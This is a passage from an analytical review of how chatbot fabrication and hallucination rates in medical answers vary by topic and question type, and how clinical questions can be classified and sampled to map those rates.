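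Even the ranking of the fields is uncertain, because each field had only ten questions. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the nutrition questions may have pushed harder than the vaccine ones. Different experts rated each field, so nutrition would also look worse if its raters were stricter. The researchers acknowledge that questions written to draw out misinformation overstate the rate in ordinary use.

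Question type also made a large difference. Closed questions asked the chatbot to choose from set responses, often with one correct answer, while open questions usually asked for a list. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) reports 40 highly problematic answers to open questions. The audit found 49 in total, so the other nine were answers to closed questions. If the two formats had equal numbers of questions, the rates were 32% for open questions and 7% for closed ones.

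Open questions resemble clinical use more closely, since users rarely supply a list of possible answers. Answers to them also contain more claims, so the gap doesn't show that individual claims were less reliable.

### What people actually ask

Real conversations avoid the problem of constructed questions, but the available studies measure something other than fabrication. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* reports a hallucination rate of 36.36% for medical and health information, compared with 31.4% for all answers. It gives no count behind the health figure. Its 400 conversations fall into 24 topic groups, about 17 each on average, and 36.36% could be 4 of 11, 8 of 22 or 12 of 33. Even with 33 items in the health group, the overall rate would predict about ten hallucinations instead of 12, so the study gives little reason to think that health was worse than average.

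Its definition of hallucination was also broad. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 were conflicts with the user's input, such as describing what amphetamine is when the user had asked how to make it. The annotators had degrees in computing rather than medicine. The conversations date from 2023, and almost half came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, with only 1.25% from GPT-4. The rates are a useful historical record but weak evidence about current systems.

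*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* is a much larger and more recent study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 health conversations, dated up to February 2026, from 754 people. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or lower.

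The share of conversations that were high-risk varied about fourfold by question type. Depending on the country, it was 39.8% to 47.7% for managing a known condition, 33.4% to 40.3% for symptoms, and 7.9% to 11.9% for general health information. Questions about a known condition had the highest share in all four countries, followed closely by symptom questions, which makes this order more credible than if it came from one small sample.

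These figures are still not fabrication rates. The judge considered how likely and severe any harm would be, so a minor mistake about chest pain could score worse than a gross mistake about vitamins. Longer conversations also contain more answers that might score badly, and people may discuss symptoms at greater length than general facts. Garimella and Roy Chowdhury coded 128 high-risk conversations themselves and found incorrect or harmful advice, a category that includes missing safety warnings, in 61. In 56, the model failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the situation was.

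The ranking of question types by risk also changed when the judge knew more about the user. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers gave the judge health information from the user's earlier chats. The high-risk share of fitness conversations rose from 27.6–38.0% to 54.8–68.0%, which placed a seemingly safe type among the riskiest. For example, exercise advice that suits most people may be dangerous after surgery. A breakdown of fabrication rates would not show this risk, because accurate advice can still be wrong for the person who receives it.

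Newer models were not consistently safer. The high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The study can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the period in which people used it. Still, a rate measured on an old model could be too low or too high for its successor.

### Newer models, one subject at a time

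Several evaluations use models from the GPT-5 generation, but most cover one disease or subject, so they can't show how a system's rate changes between topics. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counted fabricated references in answers about rosacea, a skin condition. The fabricated share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to fabricate one. These results show that models newer than GPT-4o still fabricate citations, but the rates vary too widely for a single rosacea figure to be very informative.

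Accuracy studies show large differences between chatbots on the same questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Copilot each made such statements in four of their 11 answers, and ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%, on a subject where the chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit did comparatively well.

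Comparing fabrication rates for different topics across studies is unreliable, because a higher rate for wrist injuries than for vaccines could result from using open questions in one study and multiple choice in the other.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* covers five fields in one evaluation, including epidemiology and occupational medicine. It has only 15 questions, or about three per field. The evaluation may help to compare the five chatbots it tested, but a couple of unusually hard questions could reverse the ranking of the fields.

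### Rare facts

Models may fabricate more on some topics because the relevant facts appear rarely in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents. When they retrained a model without some of these documents, its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell, which suggests that the link is causal.

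Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other knowledge. They consider a model trained only to predict text, whose probabilities match how often things occur. Under some further conditions, its hallucination rate for such facts will be close to the proportion of them that appear exactly once in the training text. In an example from Kalai and colleagues (2025), if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

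Medicine contains many arbitrary facts, such as the number of patients in a small trial or the telephone number of a local clinic. A model could infer other facts. For instance, a patient with kidney failure may need a lower dose of a drug that the kidneys remove.

The general reviews by GPT-4o fit the rarity explanation well, with fabrication rising from 3% for depression to 17% for binge eating and 32% for body dysmorphic disorder. The specialised reviews fit less well. Digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder had the fewest trials, but its review had a lower fabrication rate than both the specialised review on binge eating and the general review of body dysmorphic disorder. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because there was only one text for each combination of disorder and review type.

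Kalai and Vempala's mathematical argument also does not explain why models invent citations because, as they point out, references to publications tend to appear more than once in the training text. Rarity could still matter through the weaker, gradual effect that Kandpal and colleagues found.

Other results are harder to explain by how much has been written about a topic. Depression is probably among the best documented of the ten topics in the Llama 3.3 study, but its hallucination rate was above average and much higher than the rate for specific comorbidities. Nutrition did worst in the *BMJ Open* audit, even though a great deal has been written about it. Much of that writing is unreliable, so a model may repeat a common false claim without inventing anything.

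Hallucination rates may depend on how rare the individual facts are rather than how rare the topic is. Medication is a common topic, but a user may ask about an unusual combination of drugs. A question about finding care may require the name of a service in one town. Llama 3.3 had its highest hallucination rates on these two topics, and the annotators counted invented resources as hallucinations. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not measure how often the relevant facts appeared in the model's training text.

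### Failures of reasoning

In tests by Kim and colleagues (2025), however, physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. For example, a model may correctly state that a drug can cause a rash but also say the drug caused a rash that began before the first dose. Giving the model more documents about the drug would not necessarily prevent this error.

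If reasoning is the main problem, hallucinations should be most common when a question requires the model to combine several facts. The matched comparison of situations offers some support, since longer and more difficult questions failed more often. So does the higher risk for questions about symptoms and known conditions, where ChatGPT had to apply general knowledge to a particular person. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that the information needed to avoid harm was usually in the user's history, so the model often failed to use what it had. But the judge's emphasis on potential harm could also explain much of the higher risk for these questions, and a model can use a patient's history poorly without fabricating anything.

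A further comparison by Ni and colleagues suggests that missing information may matter as much as reasoning. For 61 of the 134 hallucinations, they found at least one very similar question that had not produced a hallucination. GPT-4o then rated the differences between the questions from 0 to 3. Ambiguity scored highest, at 2.77, followed by missing clinical details, at 2.65. One question that produced a hallucination, "How long does depression last?", could refer to a single episode or to a lifelong condition. The ratings need some caution. GPT-4o came within one point of the human score 93% of the time, but one point is a large allowance on a four-point scale.

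Faulty reasoning is a poor explanation for invented citations. Reasoning fails when a model draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts, whereas a model that cites a nonexistent paper has made up a plausible title, author list and journal. Kim and colleagues report a high share of reasoning failures across a broader group of errors, and the share among fabrications alone could be much lower.

The two explanations can both be right. Rare facts plausibly explain invented doses, studies and services, while reasoning failures better explain wrong conclusions about a patient. As models improve, reasoning failures may make up a larger share of errors even if their number stays the same, because a larger model or a good retrieval system can fill many gaps in knowledge.

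To test the two explanations directly, researchers could vary rarity and reasoning separately within one system. They could ask for the doses of common and rarely prescribed drugs, first as plain questions and then as patient cases that require adjusting for kidney function and a second medicine. A higher rate for rare drugs in the plain questions would support the rarity explanation, while a higher rate in the cases than in the plain questions, for both common and rare drugs, would support the reasoning explanation. They would also need to report fabrications per claim, because answers to the cases would probably be longer.

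The result would affect how a developer groups questions when measuring fabrication rates. If rarity mattered most, "cardiology" would be too broad a topic because it combines well-known drugs with obscure ones. If reasoning mattered most, the developer would gain more by separating plain requests for facts from questions about a particular patient.

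## How are clinical questions sorted into topics and types?

Labelling every question by both topic and type lets a developer tell whether a system fabricates about a particular disease or in answer to a particular kind of question. Doctors in every specialty ask about drug doses, so a system that invents doses would have slightly higher hallucination rates in cardiology, psychiatry and paediatrics. If the questions were sorted only by topic, a developer couldn't see from the table that doses were the common cause. Sorting only by type would make problems with a single disease hard to find, because they would be spread thinly across questions about doses, causes and tests.

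Models can be expected to make different kinds of errors on each type of question. The answer to a dose question is a number that a drug label either contains or does not, while the answer to "What causes this symptom?" is a list that can also be wrong by leaving something out. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* separates numerical questions from conceptual ones, on the hypothesis that splitting text into small pieces makes models worse at handling numbers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) groups test questions by both specialty and type because an overall score hides how difficulty varies across each.

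### The taxonomy of Ely and colleagues

Several later studies use a list of question types drawn from questions collected in doctors' offices in eastern Iowa. For *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care*, Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (1999) visited 103 randomly chosen family doctors for two half days each and collected 1,101 questions. Between patients, an observer wrote down whatever the doctor was unsure about, from a clear question ("What's the dose of metformin?") to a passing doubt about a rash.

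The team sorted these into 63 topics, based mainly on medical specialties, and 69 generic types. To make a type, they replaced the particulars of a question with a letter, so that questions about the doses of atorvastatin and metformin both became "What is the dose of drug X?" Three types made up 24% of all questions:

- "What is the cause of symptom X?"
- "What is the dose of drug X?"
- "How should I manage disease or finding X?"

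The 25 commonest types covered 81%, so a map may need only a modest number of types to cover most of its traffic.

The topic list is less suitable for a map. Its most common topic, drug prescribing, covered 19% of the questions but is a kind of information rather than a medical subject. For example, a question about the dose of amoxicillin for a one-year-old had prescribing as its primary topic and paediatric infectious disease only as its secondary one. A map built on primary topics would separate almost a fifth of the questions from their specialties, and the topic and question type of those questions would be much the same.

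In *A taxonomy of generic clinical questions*, Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (2000) tested the types on 295 questions from 49 primary care doctors in Oregon. They reworded some types, merged others and added new ones, ending with 64 types on four levels. The five areas at the first level are diagnosis, treatment, management, epidemiology and non-clinical questions. Management covers questions about what to do next that don't distinguish between tests and treatments. Each area then branches into narrower categories. One doctor asked whether a patient who got headaches from lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, could somehow keep taking it. That question belongs under treatment, then drug prescribing, then adverse effects, and finally giving a drug despite its adverse effects.

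Across the combined 1,396 questions, the most common types were the drug of choice for a condition (11%), the cause of a symptom (8%) and the test indicated in a situation (8%). Doses had dropped out of the top three. The revision changed the boundaries of the types as well as the set of questions, and a type's share depends partly on how broadly it is defined, so the drop doesn't show that Oregon doctors cared less about doses.

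Eleven people then coded the same 100 questions, and their average agreement on the exact type was 55%. The kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.53. It rose to 0.62 when the researchers compared only the first two levels (26 categories) and to 0.70 for the five broad areas. Investigators with previous coding experience had a kappa of 0.68 on the full list, compared with 0.47 for the other coders.

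During the revision, coders disagreed about how to classify a question on whether to pursue silent ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart without symptoms) in an 80-year-old woman with known coronary disease. Most chose management, but two chose diagnostic evaluation. The team wrote 37 guidelines for such ambiguities. In this case, coders should choose diagnostic evaluation only if treatment could not reasonably be part of the answer.

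The two-level version is probably the best starting point for a map, since coders apply it more consistently and it needs far fewer cells. But its drug prescribing category combines doses with side effects and the choice of drug. A team worried about invented doses could split only that category.

### How the mix changes with the setting

General practitioners in Australia and New Zealand ask colleagues online a different mix of questions. Albarqouni, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Role of professional networks on social media in addressing clinical questions*, found 204 clinical questions in three weeks of posts to a closed Facebook group. Of these, 43% were about treatment and 29% were about diagnosis. The most common single type was whether a treatment works or is indicated (17%), and dose questions were not among the ten most common types.

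A doctor can look up a dose faster than colleagues can reply, which may explain the absence. In Iowa, dose questions were the only type that doctors routinely tried to answer at the time. A system that answers within seconds might therefore receive many more dose questions than a forum does. If so, a team that used the forum's frequencies would give dose questions too little weight.

Question types also vary between specialties within a single service. *Evaluation of the First Year(s) of Physicians Collaboration* (Sanavro, van der Worp and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,674 cases that Dutch general practitioners posted to a platform for advice from hospital specialists. Diagnosis came up in 72% of dermatology cases, non-drug treatment in 50% of surgical cases, and medication in 43% of cases in gynaecology and paediatrics. A fabrication rate for dermatology on that platform would therefore largely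 reflect diagnosis questions.

The mix of question types can differ sharply even within one specialty and one city. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?* (Graever, Karunananthan and colleagues, 2025) compared two services through which primary care doctors in Rio de Janeiro consult cardiologists. One runs on WhatsApp, and its cardiologist typically replied in 19 minutes. Diagnosis accounted for 73% of its sampled questions, nearly all of them about a heart tracing. The other, a research project focused on heart failure, used a web platform, and replies typically took about two days. Diagnosis accounted for 9% of its 68 questions, and most of the rest were about treatment or management.

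Suppose both groups of doctors used the same AI system, which fabricates in 8% of its answers to cardiology diagnosis questions and 2% of its other cardiology answers. With the first service's mix of questions, the system's overall cardiology rate would be 0.73 × 8% + 0.27 × 2%, or about 6.4%. With the second's, it would be about 2.5%. Someone comparing these two rates would think the system had behaved differently, when only the mix of questions differed. A map with both topic and question type as axes would show the same 8% and 2% for both services.

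Kim, Bartlett and Lehmann (2005), in *Information resource preferences by general pediatricians in office settings*, described invented cases in genetics and infectious disease to 20 paediatricians by telephone and asked what they would want to know. Most of the paediatricians' general medical questions matched one of the Ely types, but two kinds had no explicit match. One was about which form of a disease the child had, such as the type of sickle cell disease. The other was about what new or experimental treatments existed and where a patient could get them.

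The study used only 20 doctors and invented cases, so it can't show how common these questions are in practice. The second kind should still be its own type, because it asks for recent trials and named centres, rare facts that a model might fabricate. Coding it as "What is the drug of choice for condition X?" would mix it with much easier questions about standard drugs.

Doctors also ask language models for things they would not have looked for in a textbook. In *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of models on clinicians' own queries, only a third of the queries concerned medical knowledge and evidence. In others, clinicians asked for a simple way to explain headaches to patients or a template for an infertility assessment. The Ely list has no obvious type for a request to write a document, so a map for a current system needs one.

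### Patients' questions

Patients may not know which specialty their problem belongs to, and they often describe it over several messages. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) built a scheme for classifying such conversations with the help of two clinicians. They applied it to HealthChat-11K, a collection of 25,000 user messages from about 11,000 English-language health conversations with chatbots.

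Each conversation is assigned one of 21 specialties. The list follows American specialty certificates but also includes subjects that matter to the public, such as dentistry, diet and fitness. Each message then gets one or more codes for what the user is doing. Sixteen of the 32 codes cover requests, such as asking what a test is for, what treatment costs or whether a symptom is an emergency. Others cover describing a symptom, disagreeing with the chatbot or expressing fear. General health, mental health and diet were the most prominent specialties, and users most often asked about treatments and lifestyle changes.

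This scheme puts general questions of the form "What is X?" under general health, even when X is a specialist subject, so "What is a vasectomy?" would count as general health rather than urology. If simple definitions are easy for a model, this rule removes easy questions from every specialty, and each specialty's fabrication rate will look higher than under a scheme that sorts by subject alone. The scheme also assigns one specialty to each conversation, which does not fit a conversation that moves from a rash to a sleeping problem. For a hallucination map, it would be better to label each question separately and show the labeller the earlier messages.

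A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, assigned all the labels. A person checked the message codes at the level of detail that separates treatment questions from test questions and found 84% correct. A second person checked ten examples of every label, including the specialties, and found at least eight correct for each. Because ten is a small sample, a label that scored eight could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

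Human coders find patients' questions hard to classify too. *Analysis of clinical uncertainties by health professionals and patients*, a study of questions about treating schizophrenia, had to leave patients' questions out of one analysis, partly because raters agreed poorly on the patient group, treatment, comparison and outcome in each question. Researchers teach clinicians to structure questions around these four elements.

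### Fixed schemes and clusters

A team can take its topics from an existing list or have software find them. The forum study used an existing list, the second version of the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which the World Organization of Family Doctors endorses. The study sorted its questions into 17 chapters. Most cover a body system, and others cover pregnancy, psychological problems and social problems.

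Topics based on body systems overlap less than those based on specialties. A child's ear infection could belong to paediatrics, infectious disease or ear, nose and throat medicine, but in ICPC-2 it goes in the ear chapter. ICPC-2 can be too coarse for cancer, which has no chapter of its own, so a skin tumour is grouped with other skin problems. Teams can adapt the classification. *Evaluation of an electronic consultation service in psychiatry for primary care providers* combined ICPC-2 with categories from the service's own specialists, and used the Ely list for question types.

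Clustering software sorts questions without a list of categories. It turns each question into numbers, as Ren's system for midwives does, and groups questions whose numbers are close. A person or a language model then reads some questions from each group and names the group.

Clusters are less stable over time. If the software regroups the questions each quarter, "heart medicines" may split in two or take in questions about blood pressure, and the team can't compare its hallucination rate with the previous quarter's. The team can instead keep the old groups and assign each new question to the nearest one, but it then has a fixed scheme without written rules. Published classifications also change (the Rio study used ICPC-3), but revisions come years apart.

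Clusters can also be harder to interpret, since software may group questions by their wording or by the kind of answer they need. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, one of the most common themes from automatic grouping of OpenEvidence questions was "therapeutics and toxicity". This is closer to a question type than a topic, so breaking results down by both theme and type would partly repeat the same information.

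Fixed schemes and clustering are more evenly matched on rare subjects. A fixed scheme keeps a row for each subject it lists, however few questions arrive. Only one of the 204 forum questions concerned the ear, which is too few to estimate a rate, but the row makes the shortage of data visible. Clustering would probably have put that question in a larger group. However, a fixed list has no row for a subject that emerged after it was written, so a wave of questions about a new disease may go unnoticed in an old category or in "other".

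Question types seem to fit new diseases better than topics do, because doctors facing a new disease still want to know which test to order and which drug to give. *Linking COVID‐19 guidance for healthcare providers* (Phengphoo, Taber and colleagues, 2020) found that the limited treatment guidance then available, and some of the testing guidance, fitted existing Ely types.

For most maps, it is sensible to publish rates for a fixed list of categories and use clustering to check what the list misses. The "other" category is the obvious place to look. In HealthChat-11K it held roughly 10% of the data. Paruchuri and colleagues read 100 of its messages and found recurring questions about AI in medicine, the legality of treatments in different countries, and vaccines and masks. If one of these subjects grew, it could become a new row while the other rows stayed the same.

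### A question with two topics

Suppose a woman asks whether she can take the antidepressant sertraline while breastfeeding. The question's type is clear because the Ely list has a type for treatment safety and contraindications, which explicitly includes pregnancy and breastfeeding. Its topic could be either mental health or childbearing.

Existing schemes differ in how they classify a question that involves both a mother's depression and her baby's exposure to a drug. Under the 1999 Iowa rules, the primary topic would be prescribing and the secondary topic would be a specialty. Ely and colleagues also needed 43 rules, which they called arbitrary, to keep their topics consistent. For example, osteoporosis went under endocrinology, but hormone replacement therapy went under obstetrics and gynaecology. Under the HealthChat-11K instructions, the labeller must identify the most critical issue,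 and two careful labellers could disagree about whether that is the mother's depression or the baby's exposure.

A better rule for a map is to take the condition under treatment as the primary topic and the circumstance that complicates it as the secondary one. The question then gets three labels:

1. Its primary topic is mental health, because the drug treats depression.
2. Its secondary topic is pregnancy and childbearing.
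3. Its type is safety and contraindications.

The same rule puts a question about anticoagulant dosing for atrial fibrillation in a patient with kidney failure under cardiology, with kidney disease as the secondary topic. Sorting by the treated condition is also somewhat arbitrary, but labellers can do it without judging which risk matters most.

In the main table, the question should count once, under its primary topic. Counting it under both would make the traffic shares add up to more than 100%, and the weighted sum of the cell rates would no longer equal the overall rate. On the Dutch platform, where one case could contain several questions, the three most common types alone add up to 112% of cases. A separate table can list each question under every topic it covers, so someone interested in breastfeeding can still find this one.

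Questions with two types need the same treatment. For example, "What is this rash, and which cream should I use?" asks for both a diagnosis and a drug. *ClinAlign* (2026) has a language model choose one primary task and up to two secondary tasks for each question, and this would also work for a map of hallucination rates.

Secondary labels can also make a scheme look more reliable than it is. The Iowa topics had a kappa of 0.91, but the researchers counted two coders as agreeing if they had chosen any topic in common, whether as primary or secondary. Agreement on the primary topic alone was probably lower, which matters for a table that counts each question once, because it uses only the primary topic.

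### How labelling errors shrink differences

Wrong labels move questions between topics, so each topic's measured rate mixes its own fabrication rate with those of other topics. Suppose the system fabricates in 10% of answers on topic A and 2% of answers on topic B, and each topic has 1,000 questions. The labelling software puts 20% of each topic's questions under the other. The questions labelled A now include 800 from A, with 80 fabricated answers, and 200 from B, with four, so the measured rate for A is 8.4%. The questions labelled B have 16 fabricated answers from B and 20 from A, so the measured rate for B is 3.6%.

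The damage is worse when the risky topic is rare. In the last column below, there are 1,000 questions on A and 9,000 on B, with the same 20% error.

| | True rate | Measured rate, equal traffic | Measured rate, A has 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 10% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Topic B | 2% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| A's rate divided by B's | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

In the last column, 1,800 B questions mislabelled as A outnumber the 800 correctly labelled A questions. A appears to receive 26% of the traffic instead of 10%, and its measured rate falls by more than half. The overall rate stays at 2.8%, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Collecting more questions would only make the wrong rates more precise.

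In practice, labelling errors mostly occur between neighbouring topics, such as anxiety and depression, and ambiguous questions are probably the most likely to be mislabelled. Ni and colleagues found that ambiguity was also the main difference between mental health questions that produced hallucinations and similar questions that did not. If ambiguous questions produce hallucinations more often, mislabelling could cause a disproportionate number of fabrications to be counted under the wrong topic.

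To find these errors, two people should independently label a random sample of questions, settle their disagreements, and compare their labels with the software's for each pair of topics. The comparison needs to be by pair because an average accuracy of 80% might mean that every topic is slightly unreliable or that the software often confuses two particular topics. A clearer written rule may separate two confused topics, and if it doesn't, the team should merge them.

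Letting the software leave a question unclassified also reduces wrong labels. For *MedPT* (2025), a collection of patients' questions in Brazilian Portuguese, researchers told a language model to pick exactly one of seven types and to answer "Others" when it could not classify a question with confidence. This keeps doubtful questions out of the named types, but they still need a separate row in the results, with its own fabrication rate. If the hardest questions end up in that row, omitting it would make the system look safer than it is.

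## Where does a representative set of questions come from?

A hallucination map should cover the questions that one system receives from its own users, so the best test questions come from that system's logs. For a hospital's prescribing assistant, these are the questions its doctors, nurses and pharmacists type, including vague and misspelt ones. The team also has to know each question's probability of selection so that it can weight the results to represent all of the system's traffic. Few published evaluations meet both conditions. Logs contain private information and usually belong to companies, so researchers often take their questions from elsewhere.

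### What each source leaves out

| Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The system's own logs | Questions that users take elsewhere or have given up asking |
| Another service's logs | Questions particular to this system's users, and the right proportions of the rest |
| Questions observed in clinics | The wording people would type, and their follow-up questions |
| Examination items | Questions with missing details or no settled answer |
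| Benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) | How often users ask each kind of question |
| Questions written by a model | Needs and wording that the model and its instructions did not anticipate |

Even a system's own logs can be unrepresentative. If paediatricians get poor answers and stop asking, later logs won't include their questions. Hallucination rates measured on those logs will still be correct for current use, but they won't show the risk if the paediatricians come back. A hospital that buys a commercial system may also have to negotiate with the vendor for access to the logs, and should probably do so before signing the contract.

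Clinic observation captures some questions that logs miss. The observers who collected the Iowa questions behind the Ely taxonomy wrote down passing doubts that a doctor might never have typed into a computer. These records help a developer find unmet needs, but they can't show how a doctor would word the query or what she would ask after a disappointing answer.

Examination items have the opposite problem of being too complete. An item usually supplies every fact needed to reach its one correct answer, whereas a real user may forget to mention the patient's kidney function, and the system then has to detect the omission. A model can write questions with such gaps, but only as often as someone asks it to. In the mental health study by Ni and colleagues, the number of medication questions, 174, resulted from how the researchers combined their lists and does not reflect how often people ask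 about medication.

A system that has not yet launched has no logs, so questions written by local clinicians are a reasonable start. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, took this approach in Kenya, drawing 507 clinical scenarios at random from a pool of 5,107 that covered 12 areas of nursing competence. The random draw preserves the mix of the pool, but the pool itself may not match what nurses would ask a working system. A team that starts this way should therefore replace the questions once it has a few weeks of real use.

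### What query logs show

Logs from different services contain very different mixes of questions. *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 106,942 queries that 989 physicians put to language models between August 2023 and April 2024. Medical research accounted for 60.20% of the queries and clinical practice for 12.25%. In a random sample of these queries, about one in eight would therefore be clinical, and the overall fabrication rate would mostly reflect answers to research queries.

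The mix also varied by device, with clinical questions making up 26.4% of queries from phones and 10.7% of those from computers. A vendor's overall fabrication rate could therefore change just because it released a phone app. The logs end in April 2024, and physicians may well use language models differently now, so the exact shares are less useful than the size of the differences.

AskTrip, run by Trip Database, answers clinicians' questions from published evidence. In January 2026, Trip Database described the first 10,000 questions users asked. Between a third and a half were about treatment or management, typically less than 10% were about diagnosis, and even fewer were about prognosis. Pharmacists asked almost entirely about medicines. Nurses asked more often about practical care, measurements and protocols, and many of these questions fell outside the usual categories.

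Trip Database infers that clinicians mainly use the service when deciding what to do next. They may also take their diagnostic questions elsewhere. The doctors in Rio de Janeiro, for example, used WhatsApp mostly to ask about heart tracings, which are easy to photograph and send to a colleague. People choose a tool partly by what they think it does well, and each tool's log reflects that choice. This is a good reason not to borrow the proportions of questions in another service's log, even when its users have the same jobs.

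Trip Database also found that the strength of the evidence varied with the question. Answers about treatment often rested on guidelines, systematic reviews or large trials. Evidence was thinner for rare conditions, for patients with several diseases (whom trials often exclude) and for questions about how to organise care. If a model is asked for a guideline that doesn't exist, it could invent one. Nobody has shown from these logs that models do this more often on such questions, but a test set made up of questions about well-studied treatments would not test for it.

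### What benchmarks contain

Developers often report results on public benchmarks, but until recently it was hard to tell what kinds of questions those benchmarks contained. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, all of whom work for Apple, labelled 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. GPT-5.2 labelled the questions in four of them, and a rule-based program labelled the other two, which consist of synthetic sleep and fitness data. Two physicians reviewed GPT-5.2's labels for 80 questions and judged about 97% of the labels reasonable.

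One of the six is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, which physicians helped to write. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these because they came from health professionals. Of the 3,692 that remained, 37.5% asked about symptoms, 7.7% asked to learn about a health topic and 7.3% were about wellness and lifestyle. The symptom questions included requests for a management plan (18.4% of the 3,692), for advice on whether or where to seek care (10.6%) and for possible diagnoses (8.4%).

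HealthSearchQA, a set of short search-engine questions, has almost the reverse pattern, in which 83.4% of questions were requests to learn about a topic and 12.0% were about symptoms.

Neither mix is obviously right for a public chatbot. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot in which nearly one in five involved assessing personal symptoms or managing a condition. The categories don't match exactly, but HealthBench appears to contain a much larger share of symptom questions than Copilot receives. That could be sensible for a safety test, since symptom questions carry more risk than general ones, but it means HealthBench's proportions can't be used as estimates of traffic shares.

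Across all six benchmarks, the researchers describe four gaps:

- Few questions mentioned children (6.4%) or adults over 65 (4.6%), and malaria and tuberculosis hardly appeared.
- Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of questions and preventive care for 2.7%, compared with 39% and 23% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States.
- Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%.
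- Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 questions and self-harm in 36, mostly in posts from online medical forums.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The "adult" category includes questions that mention no age, so an 80-year-old who asks what sciatica is would count as a standard adult. Doctor visits are also a doubtful benchmark for chatbot questions, because people see a doctor for a blood pressure check or a vaccination without having a question to type. The researchers call the outside figures approximate.

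The pooled percentages also depend on how the researchers counted. They turned 857 synthetic case studies of sleep and fitness data into 3,271 prompts, over a sixth of the total, and labelled every prompt as wellness. Without those prompts, the share of questions about chronic disease rises from 5.5% to 6.7%, which is still low. The share about older adults falls, because 659 of those 861 questions came from the same synthetic cases. In the other four benchmarks, only 1.3% of questions mentioned someone over 65.

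The shortage of crisis questions is the most serious gap for a map. Only nine of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts came from HealthBench or the wearable-data sets, too few to estimate a rate for such a dangerous cell. Good results on other subjects offer little reassurance here, because questions about crisis and suicidality had by far the highest omission rate in the mental health study by Ni and colleagues. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence on whether models perform worse on the missing subjects.

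### Two opposite rankings of OpenEvidence

In June 2026, two evaluations used real physicians' questions and reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence. A *Nature Medicine* paper by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues ranked it below three general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues ranked it above three such models, two of which were newer versions of those in the *Nature Medicine* paper.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
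|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | An organisation's internal ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Physicians who rated answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method of rating | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
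| Published questions | A sample | All 620 |

In each case, the kind of tool that the questions came from performed best. Feng and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the disagreement is that physicians learn what each tool does well and direct their questions accordingly. A log of ChatGPT questions would then favour general-purpose models, and a log of OpenEvidence questions would favour OpenEvidence.

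It can't be the whole reason, because the two studies also disagreed on HealthBench, which both used. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that GPT scored 88.0% on realistic health conversations in the *Nature Medicine* study, against 62.6% for OpenEvidence. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence won on accuracy more often than it lost, by 14.1 percentage points, and it also led on every other measure.

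The judging method is therefore a likely cause. HealthBench normally gives an answer credit for each expected point it covers, using a list of criteria written in advance. A physician who compares two answers can reward anything she finds useful, including length. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on all five measures.

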